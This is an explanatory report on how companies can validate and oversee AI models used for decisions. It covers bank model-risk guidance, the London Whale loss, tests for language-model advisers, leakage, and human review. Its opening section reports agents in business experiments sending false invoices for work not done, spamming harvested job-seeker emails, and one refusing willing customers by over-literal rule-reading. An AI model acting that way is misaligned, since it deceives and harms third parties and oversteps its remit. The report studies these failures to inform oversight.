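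The agent's decision to dismiss an employee, which drew particular attention, involved less delegation than it seemed to. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) explains that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, until Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out.

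A vague goal can do more damage than a forgotten policy. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) describes giving seven models $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job-seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The experimenters cancelled the invoices at once, but a company whose agent did this would have had to explain it to its customers.

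The latest test had stricter rules and newer models. On November 30, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five online businesses they had devised themselves, with $1,000 for each. All 15 had lost money by the end of the test, according to the scoreboard on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the revenue figures.

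| Model | Average loss per business | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 | $128 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away willing customers because it read a rule about 24-hour delivery too literally. Claude Fable 5.2 sold permit reports to builders and programmes for funerals, but spent more on advertising than it earned in sales. The losses exclude the cost of running the models. Few businesses started by people make a profit in 77 hours, so the result is weak evidence about what the agents could do in a year. But it does show how a measure of success can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a company that judged its purchasing agent only by the money it lost might end up with an agent that bought nothing.

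Agents seem to do better under human direction, although most of the evidence comes from people with an interest in saying so. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes two founders who built two automated biology laboratories and then gave an agent the job of building a third. The agent is managing a budget of about $500,000, buying instruments and instructing contractors. An investor quoted in the article met an entrepreneur whose company had a drug in animal testing and no employees. Neither project has yet produced results that an outsider could judge. In the laboratory project, though, the founders chose the goal and had recorded what they learned from the first two, so the agent had a precise task and some past cases to follow.

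A company trying an agent can let it do the research while keeping control of the money. In the second phase of Project Vend, the agent could compare suppliers and prices by itself, but Anthropic gave it no way to pay, so a person had to check every purchase.

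## Testing a model before relying on it

Once a company has decided how far to rely on a model, it needs to check, before and during use, that the model is good enough for that purpose. This is called validation. Banks have the most experience with it, and their methods work well for models that make the same kind of prediction repeatedly. A language model that advises on a single acquisition needs different tests, and even these cannot establish whether its overall recommendation is right.

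### The US banking regulators' standard

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced a 2011 guidance document on models with a shorter one, known as SR 26-2. They wrote it mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but most of it would suit any company that relies on a model.

The regulators define model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The output may be wrong, or people may use an accurate model for a purpose it does not suit. How much checking a model needs depends partly on its materiality, meaning how much the business relies on it and for what purpose. A sales forecast for one shop has low materiality, but the same method has high materiality if the company uses it to decide whether to build a factory.

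Validation begins by checking the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design suits its purpose. A reviewer examines the data, the assumptions and the developers' choices. In the earlier house-price example, a reviewer could have found the flaw just by thinking about which owners would accept an offer. When a model is too complex to follow, the regulators suggest measuring how its inputs affect its output or comparing it with other models.

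Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. Suppose a lender trained a model on loans from 2018 to 2022. It can test the model on other loans from those years that the developers held back (an out-of-sample test) and on loans from 2023 (an out-of-time test). The out-of-time test is more demanding and closer to real use because the lender will apply the model to future borrowers. As with gaps between groups, the lender should decide beforehand how much error it will accept.

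Ongoing monitoring continues these checks once the model is in use, because customers, products and markets change. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model before it has been validated, the regulators suggest telling users about its limitations and restricting its use or watching it more closely.

Testing depends on effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and enough standing to get the model changed. A retailer without a validation department could ask a finance analyst to review the marketing team's model. Standing is probably the hardest to arrange. A director can get some idea of a reviewer's standing by asking when the reviewer last delayed or blocked a model, and what happened next.

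A company still needs to validate a model it buys. A hiring model that works well for an airline, for example, might do badly at a law firm. Suppliers often keep their code and data secret, but the regulators still recommend that a bank learn how the model works and what data the developers used, and compare its output with results in the bank's own business.

Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance in SR 26-2, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), this change is deliberate, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were binding.

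### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, approved a faulty risk model nine months after the 2011 guidance came out. In 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The value of these contracts depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The office's positions were so large that other traders nicknamed one of its London staff the "London Whale". The bank's management task force and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published reports on the loss in 2013.

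The model calculated value at risk, or VaR, which JPMorgan defined as the daily loss a portfolio should exceed on only 5% of days. In January 2012 the investment office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. Meanwhile, the investment office pressed the bank's model reviewers to approve a new VaR model that the office expected to give a much lower figure.

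The reviewers approved the model at the end of January, and the office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. According to the Senate report, the net face value of the portfolio's contracts then grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March.

The task force found that the mathematician who developed the model had never built a VaR model before and had not received the support he asked for. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which halved the result. For a rise from 100 to 110, it would give 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force could not establish how much of the fall in VaR came from this error.

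The reviewers noticed that the manual process was prone to error, but they approved the model on the understanding that the investment office would automate it, which never happened. They also required only limited testing against past results. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the office, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the flaws. The reviewers were outside the office and knew enough to see a problem, but they seem to have lacked the standing or the will to reject the model.

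More thorough outcomes analysis might well have exposed the problem. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses exceed a VaR figure half its proper size on about 20% of days instead of 5%, or about 12 of 60 trading days instead of 3. In May the bank abandoned the new model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

As the office took on more risk, the model made it appear to be within its limits. The model did not cause the trades to lose money, and managers ignored other warnings. The case also shows a possible weakness in SR 26-2's definition of a model, which leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model because it used statistical theory, but a company that checks the theory and not the spreadsheets could miss the same kind of mistake.

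### What regulators expect for language models

The regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of SR 26-2 because these are new and rapidly evolving. They promised to issue a public request for information "in the near future" on how banks use such systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) accepts that rules written for statistical models fit language models badly, but objects to removing them without a replacement.

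On November 4, the OCC (2026) published a partial replacement, a framework for its examiners. It uses the federal government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". The framework recommends judging a system by what would happen if it failed, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The framework is not binding either, but it shows banks what examiners may ask.

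Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that validating a language model once before launch may not be enough for a bank, because the model can give different answers to the same question and its supplier can change it after the bank has approved it.

The UK has not excluded language models in the same way. In *SS1/23* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the harm from a model's weaknesses. The definition of a model includes qualitative output, so it can cover some written advice.

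The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, plans no special rules for AI. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, and that some had started using AI tools before deciding who could challenge the tools' decisions. One firm did better by testing AI-written replies to complaints on a sample of customers before using them.

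### A test procedure for a language model

None of these regulators provides a step-by-step test for a language model used as an adviser. A company can run the six tests below in a day or two. Suppose it is asking the model whether to buy the takeover target described earlier, whose largest customer provides 40% of revenue and can cancel its contract if ownership changes.

| Test | Worrying result | What the result shows |
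|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question 20 times | The model recommends buying 12 times and declining 8 times | A single answer is largely luck |
| Reverse the order of the options | The model favours whichever option comes first | Position affects the advice |
| Reverse the framing, from a "70% chance of success" to a "30% chance of failure" | The recommendation changes | Wording affects the advice |
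| Remove or alter a decisive fact | The recommendation stays the same | The advice probably did not depend on that fact |
| Check every cited source | A source does not exist or does not support the claim | Other claims in the advice need checking too |
| Compare with a simple rule | The model does no better, or cannot justify a different answer | The company may not need the model |

The company should test the model exactly as it plans to use it, with the same version, instructions, documents and search tools. Each test run should start in a new conversation, because earlier answers can influence later ones.

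Twenty identical answers are reassuring but do not prove that the model will always give the same answer. If it had a 14% chance of giving a different answer on each run, it would still give 20 identical answers in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Advice can also be consistently wrong, as GPT-4's orders for high-cost goods were in the newsvendor experiment.

Some recommendations will change by chance, so the repeated answers also give a baseline for the other tests. Suppose the model recommends buying in 18 of 20 runs with the options in one order, and in 11 of 20 with the order reversed. If order made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time, so order probably matters. A fall from 18 to 16 could easily happen by chance.

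Changing the decisive fact is probably the most informative test, and it works best in several versions. If the company rewrites the contract so that the customer can't cancel, the advice should become more favourable. If it deletes the clause, a good adviser should ask what happens to large contracts when the ownership changes. If it changes only something irrelevant, such as the name of the target's head office, the advice should stay the same, because a model can also fail by responding to every change. If the recommendation stays the same when the decisive fact changes, the model hasn't necessarily failed, because other reasons for or against the deal may outweigh that fact. The company should then check whether the model's estimate of the price or the risk has changed.

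Checking a source means confirming that it exists, supports the claim and is still current. The first check would have caught the non-existent clause in the Lanmar case. Even if every reference passes all three, the model may still have missed something relevant.

For an acquisition, the simple rule might be to pay no more than the target is worth on its own plus half the expected savings. If the target is worth $150 million alone and the savings are worth $30 million, the limit is $165 million. If the model recommends paying $180 million, its output should include a factor that the rule ignores and someone can verify, such as a valuable patent. For repeated decisions, the company can compare the model's results directly with the rule's, as CEO-Bench does.

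### Why tests on past events can mislead

A company can use past decisions to test a person who does not know how they turned out, or a statistical model trained only on earlier data. The test is less reliable for a language model, which may have read about the outcome. If a director asks a 2026 model whether Zillow should have expanded its home-buying business in early 2021, a warning about forecasting risk is poor evidence of judgement, because the training data probably includes hundreds of articles about the collapse of that business.

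This fault, called leakage, occurs when information from after the decision gets into the test. It can happen in ordinary models too. A loan model will look remarkably accurate if its data includes the number of calls from debt collectors, which the lender cannot know when the borrower applies.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured leakage in finance by asking language models for past values of economic and financial data, such as stock indices. The models could often recall exact figures from before their knowledge cut-off, the date when their training data ends, but could not recall later ones. When the researchers told a model to ignore everything after a certain date and make a forecast, it still did about as well as if it were recalling the answer. Removing company names gave little protection, because the models could often identify a company from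 a few remaining details.

Leakage can make a mediocre model look good. Suppose a model has memorized the outcomes of 40% of the past deals in a test and is right about 60% of the rest. It will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76% on the test, but only 60% on new deals. *Profit Mirage* (2025), a study of AI trading agents, found that impressive returns in historical tests tended to disappear after the models' cut-off dates.

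The effect of leakage depends on the task. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained models only on text available at each point in time. These models predicted the next day's share returns from news about as well as leading models with no such restriction, so leakage probably contributed little to the leading models' results. A model is less likely to have memorised one share's return on one day than the outcome of a famous merger.

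The safest way to test a model is to ask it about events that happened after its training cut-off, with web search turned off, or to ask it questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A buyer should ask the supplier for the cut-off date and the dates of the test cases. If the supplier has since moved to a newer model, the test may no longer be fair.

### How many cases a fair test needs

Suppose a company's decisions succeed 60% of the time without a model, and it wants to know whether a model raises this to 70%. It divides similar decisions at random into two groups and uses the model in one of them. The number of decisions needed in each group is approximately

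*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5% (the significance level). The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power). The part in square brackets measures how much luck affects the results. With rates of 70% and 60%, this comes to 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 350 decisions in each group.

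| Success rates to tell apart | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | About 30 |
| 80% and 60% | About 80 |
| 70% and 60% | About 350 |
| 65% and 60% | About 1,470 |

A lender or a large employer can collect 700 cases fairly quickly, although it may have to wait for the outcomes. A company that makes five acquisitions a year would need 140 years. If it looked only at its last ten deals and seven had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

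The test needs fewer cases if the model and the people judge the same ones, because only cases where one is right and the other wrong help show which is more accurate. If the model alone is right in 20% of cases and the people alone in 10%, about 230 cases are enough. This design works well for credit decisions or sales forecasts, but not for acquisitions, because a company makes far fewer than 230 of them.

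A supplier may offer to pool cases from many companies. Pooling can help if the decisions are similar and the supplier reports every case, but the outcome of a regional bakery's acquisition is little help in predicting the outcome of a drug company's. A board should therefore not expect a trustworthy success rate for an AI adviser on acquisitions, whoever calculates it.

### What can be tested for rare decisions

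A company can still test the facts in the advice, its consistency, and the smaller forecasts on which the decision depends.

A company that makes few major decisions can still test a model's factual accuracy, because each decision involves many facts. The AI-written investment memos discussed earlier contained about 50 to 60 claims each, so six memos of that length would give a company more than 300 claims to check against the documents. Because errors cluster, these claims provide less evidence than 300 independent cases would, but they are enough to show whether the model often misreads tables or invents sources. The company can also test consistency on as many versions of a case as it likes, without waiting for any outcome.

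Forecasts take longer to check. Before deciding on a deal, the company can have the model give probabilities for perhaps 15 events that will be settled within a year or two, such as whether the competition authority will approve the purchase by June, whether the largest customer will renew, and whether at least ten of the twelve senior engineers will stay for a year. A company that considers eight deals a year would collect 120 forecasts. These can include forecasts about deals it turns down, such as the target's sales next year, if the results become public.

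The company can then score each forecast by the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasting contests use this measure. The company should compare the model's scores with those from always predicting the base rate. If similar customers renew 60% of the time and the model predicts 80%, a renewal gives the model an error of 0.04 and the base rate an error of 0.16. If the customer leaves, the errors are 0.64 and 0.36. A model that cannot beat the base rate over a few hundred forecasts is adding little, even if it writes well. Forecasts about the same deal are often wrong together, so the company should test the model on many deals before trusting its average score.

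Good scores would justify giving more weight to the model's estimates of approval dates or customer losses. They would not show that buying the company is better than spending the money on something else, which the directors have to judge for themselves.

### Monitoring after approval

A model that passes its tests can still get worse, so the company needs to decide in advance what would make it stop and investigate. If a model gets 9% of decisions wrong, as in the earlier example, the company should expect about 9 errors in a batch of 100 decisions, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.09 × 0.91), or about 2.9. An alarm set at 18 errors would go off by chance in fewer than 1% of batches. It would almost certainly catch a jump to a 60% error rate, but if the rate doubled to 18%, it would have only about an even chance of going off in any one batch. To detect smaller changes, the company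 needs a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms, or larger batches, which take longer to collect.

When outcomes take a long time to appear, as in lending, a company can get an earlier warning by monitoring the model's inputs as well as its output. A sudden change in applicants' average income, for example, would be a warning sign. The company should also investigate results that are much better than expected, as Zillow's were before its losses.

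A company that uses a language model can keep a fixed set of test questions and repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model or its own staff change the instructions. It will only know about the supplier's changes if the supplier tells it. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), the new US framework has examiners ask whether contracts require suppliers to warn banks before changing how their AI works.

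Average accuracy is not enough for systems that can do serious damage in a single case. A purchasing agent that handles 9,999 orders correctly and then pays a fraudulent invoice for $2 million has an error rate of only 0.01%. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC's framework covers monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm.

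Someone also needs the authority to suspend the model, and the company needs another way to make the decisions in the meantime. According to the Senate report, JPMorgan's investment office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, but managers mostly responded to these warnings by raising the limits or disputing how the bank measured the risk.

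## Making human review catch errors

Many companies guard against a model's mistakes by having a person approve its output. This works only if the person can tell the model's wrong answers from its right ones. Approving everything catches no errors, but overriding the model too readily can do more harm than good. In two large field studies of companies, employees who overrode an algorithm got worse results on average, although in one of them overrides improved results for products too new for the algorithm to have data on.

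### Why reviewers miss errors

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It causes two kinds of error. Suppose a language model highlights the risky clauses in a supplier's contract. A lawyer who accepts the model's mistaken claim that a clause is harmless makes an error of commission, which means following wrong advice. If the model fails to highlight a dangerous clause and the lawyer misses it by reading only the highlighted ones, the lawyer makes an error of omission.

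Experts make errors of commission too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates in front of them. The AI made them more accurate on average, but about 7% of the time an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer because the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it made them larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more.

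*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US military academy West Point did so in 3.9%. The experiment's design could not measure errors of omission. These may be the greater danger for a board because AI summaries often leave out important caveats, and a director who reads only the summary has no reason to ask about them.

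Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many companies add this extra work by letting employees approve a recommendation with one click but making them fill in a form to reject it. Asking for a one-line reason in both cases would make the effort more equal.

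Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. In another study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after three months of working with it. A company that expects its credit officers to catch a model's mistakes should probably have them judge some cases without it.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of these but also overturns 45 of the 900 that were right. The company ends up with 100 − 30 + 45 = 115 errors, 15 more than without the review. This can happen even when the reviewer isn't careless. The reviewer here overturned only 5% of the right recommendations and was six times as likely to overturn a wrong one.

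Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Human review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, reviewers correctly overrode 3% of decisions (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03) and wrongly overrode 4.5% (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045), so only 30 of 75 overrides were right.

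A reviewer who improves the results of a poor model can worsen those of a good one, because when the model makes fewer errors, the reviewer has less to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Right answers overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 35 | 245 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
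| 2% | 20 | 6 | 49 | 63 |

This reviewer neither improves nor worsens results overall when the model is wrong about 14% of the time. A company that switches to a more accurate model should therefore check whether its review process still helps.

When some errors cost much more than others, a company needs to compare their costs as well as count them. Suppose each of the 1,000 recommendations is to pay an invoice. Paying a false invoice costs $10,000 on average, and holding back a genuine one costs $200 in delays and phone calls. The reviewer's 30 corrections then save $300,000 and the 45 mistakes cost $9,000, so the review is worth having even though it increases the number of errors.

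### What happens when employees override a model

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that had introduced an online test for applicants to a low-skilled service job. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and recruiting managers could follow or ignore the rating. The study measured success by how long new employees stayed, because turnover was the companies' main problem. The typical employee left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

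Introducing the test lengthened employees' stays by about a quarter. But the 445 managers differed widely in how often they made exceptions, such as hiring an applicant rated yellow when one rated green was available. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were 6–7% shorter, even compared with those hired by colleagues at the same location.

A manager who overrode the test might have had good reasons that it could not capture, such as an impressive interview. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Greens and yellows who had lost out to a red applicant stayed 12–14% longer than the red applicant did. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. At the companies that measured output, managers who made more exceptions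 did not hire noticeably more productive people.

The study was not an experiment, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not see job offers. A manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would therefore look like one who had ignored the test. The researchers tried to correct for this by comparing similar groups of applicants. They also warn that managers' judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs and in teamwork.

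Stronger evidence comes from an experiment at a car parts retailer. An algorithm recommended which slow-selling products each store should stop stocking, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

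George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall result was negative because most of the roughly 30,000 products were older. The algorithm had no sales history to learn from for new parts, but the buyers could ask their contacts at suppliers, who were already selling those parts to car dealers for warranty repairs.

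This suggests that a company can test any override by asking what information the person has that the model lacks. A manager who says "The supplier told me that dealers are reordering this part" has a better reason to override than one who says "I don't believe the number." Directors might therefore have more to add on an acquisition than on stock levels, since no model has much of a track record with acquisitions and directors may know the people involved. However, no field experiment has checked this, and directors may mistake a liking for the other company's chief executive for private knowledge.

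### Whether people and AI do better together

Companies often assume that a person and a model together will outperform either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, models alone and the two together. It expressed each result as *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation.

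People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI outperformed about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks that required choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, the combination seemed to do slightly better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

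The outcome depended mostly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, combining them with the AI outperformed both (effect size 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One of the experiments found both effects using the same design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
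| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. People who are bad at it cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, so they reject some of the right ones. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, which is how most companies organise review.

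These experiments mostly predate modern language models, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 results, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The losses therefore don't seem to be disappearing, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the earlier review found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022–23.

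The update also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. The earlier review had only three experiments of this kind, too few to tell whether dividing the work helped. Dividing the work may not have caused the better results, because the experiments that did so may differ from the others in other ways. AI agents carried out the update, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

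"The better of the two" is a demanding comparison for a company, which does not know in advance whether its employees or its model will be better. It can find out by testing both on the same past cases. If the model is clearly better, giving a reviewer the final decision on every case will probably lose some of the advantage. The reviewer would be more useful doing what people do better, such as finding facts that are not in the data.

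### Whether reviewers prevent unfair discrimination

The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight to prevent AI systems from discriminating unfairly. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research body, tested whether such oversight works. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. They earned more if the job applicant they chose had done well at adding up numbers, or if the loan applicant they chose had returned more of a sum of money.

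A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that the system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Those who decided without either system somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The discriminatory system also led them to choose fewer Italians. The fair system did not remove their preference for one nationality over the other.

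Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so blind obedience does not explain why they picked up its prejudice. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. An employer would get the AI's prejudice without much of the benefit of its advice. The experiment was simpler than real recruitment, where reviewers have more time and information, but a warning, professional experience and the freedom to disagree did not stop the prejudice from influencing the professionals' choices.

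Human reviewers sometimes correct a faulty system. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. An employer therefore has to measure its own reviewers' effect by comparing outcomes for different groups before and after review. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers this guidance and feedback, along with data on their own possible biases.

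### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Recording one's own view first** has the best support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on bad AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people can tell good AI advice from bad, and lists this kind of method among the few that helped. Getting a second opinion also helped. However, 20 of the 22 studies used people with no particular expertise in the task.

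An algorithm can still mislead reviewers who write down their own view first. The pathology experts had all made their own estimates first, although two weeks earlier. The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price also made a forecast before they consulted ChatGPT, and their second forecasts were worse.

Writing down an estimate before seeing the model's could also make people too stubborn. Rosbach and colleagues cite research showing that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate, even though moving halfway would be sensible if the adviser is independent and about as good as they are. If a director estimates a 60% chance and an equally good, independent model's estimate is 90%, the director should end up near 75% but will typically stop at about 69%. Having written down 60%, the director might move even less. This matters little unless the model has a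 proven record.

Evidence conflicts on whether explanations help people work with AI. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 update found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation. In the experiment that The Parliament Magazine describes, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

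The kind of explanation probably accounts for some of the disagreement. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce excessive reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase it. An explanation such as "The customer can cancel within 90 days of a change of ownership (see footnote 31)" takes a minute to check, while three persuasive paragraphs on strategic fit take days and may only make the recommendation more convincing. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, cite evidence that people examine an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, so directors are likely to check least when they like the answer.

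Both the 2024 review and Raees and Papangelis found that telling people how confident the AI is had no effect on how well they used its advice. A company may get more from the AI's confidence scores by using them to choose which cases a person reviews.

A company can plant known errors in a model's output and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff watch. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals for such "reliance drills" for AI, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether the drills improve review.

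Planted errors still let a company estimate *c*, the share of wrong recommendations that its reviewers correct. But if reviewers catch 6 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The planted errors also need to resemble the model's real ones, since reviewers who catch a misplaced decimal point may still miss an omitted lawsuit. And somebody has to remove any planted errors that the reviewers miss before the company acts on them.

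**Reviewing only selected cases** can leave fewer errors than reviewing every case. Suppose the company in the earlier example has its reviewer check only the 200 recommendations the model is least certain about, which include 60 of the 100 errors. With the same skill as before, the reviewer corrects 18 of the 60 errors and overturns 7 of the 140 correct recommendations. The company ends up with 89 errors instead of 115, and the reviewer has five times as long for each case.

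No experiment described here tests this method directly, but it fits the finding that the car-parts buyers added value only on new products. The method depends on which cases are selected for review. Nobody will check the cases where the model is wrong with high confidence, so the company should also review a random sample of the remaining 800.

Simple limits can flag the most dangerous cases for human review. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall in *Believing in Analytics* that unsupervised algorithms once priced a textbook at $23 million and, on another occasion, thousands of products at £0.01, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A rule that held back any price more than, say, 50% above or below the product's list price would have sent all of these prices to a person. A limit on the size of each price change would be less safe, because many small rises can add up to an absurd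 price. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that algorithms price the vast majority of products at the online retailer Zalando, where managers monitor the prices and can override them.

### A procedure for a board meeting on an acquisition

A board deciding on an acquisition has only one case to judge, no record of the model's accuracy on similar deals, and directors who know different things. Some of the remedies can be adapted to this situation, but no study appears to have tested the following procedure as a whole on a real board.

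| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Directors write down their estimates before seeing the model's | Evidence, mostly from novices doing simpler tasks |
| Management discloses what it gave the model | Reasoning, from evidence that inputs and wording change the advice |
| Someone outside management questions the model | Mostly reasoning, with some evidence that an AI critic helps groups |
| The board names the fact that would change its mind | Reasoning |
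| The company secretary logs overrides and later scores them | Reasoning, from evidence that overrides differ greatly in value |

Suppose management wants to pay $180 million for a company with $200 million in revenue. Its largest customer provides $80 million of that revenue and can cancel if ownership changes. A language model has recommended the deal and estimated a 90% chance that the customer stays.

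**Directors write down their estimates before seeing the model's output.** The company secretary sends out the board pack in two parts. The first contains the facts about the target but no recommendation from the model or management. Each director privately writes down the chance that the customer will stay for at least a year, the savings the company can realistically achieve and the highest price worth paying. The secretary sends the second part, with the model's output, only after every director has done this.

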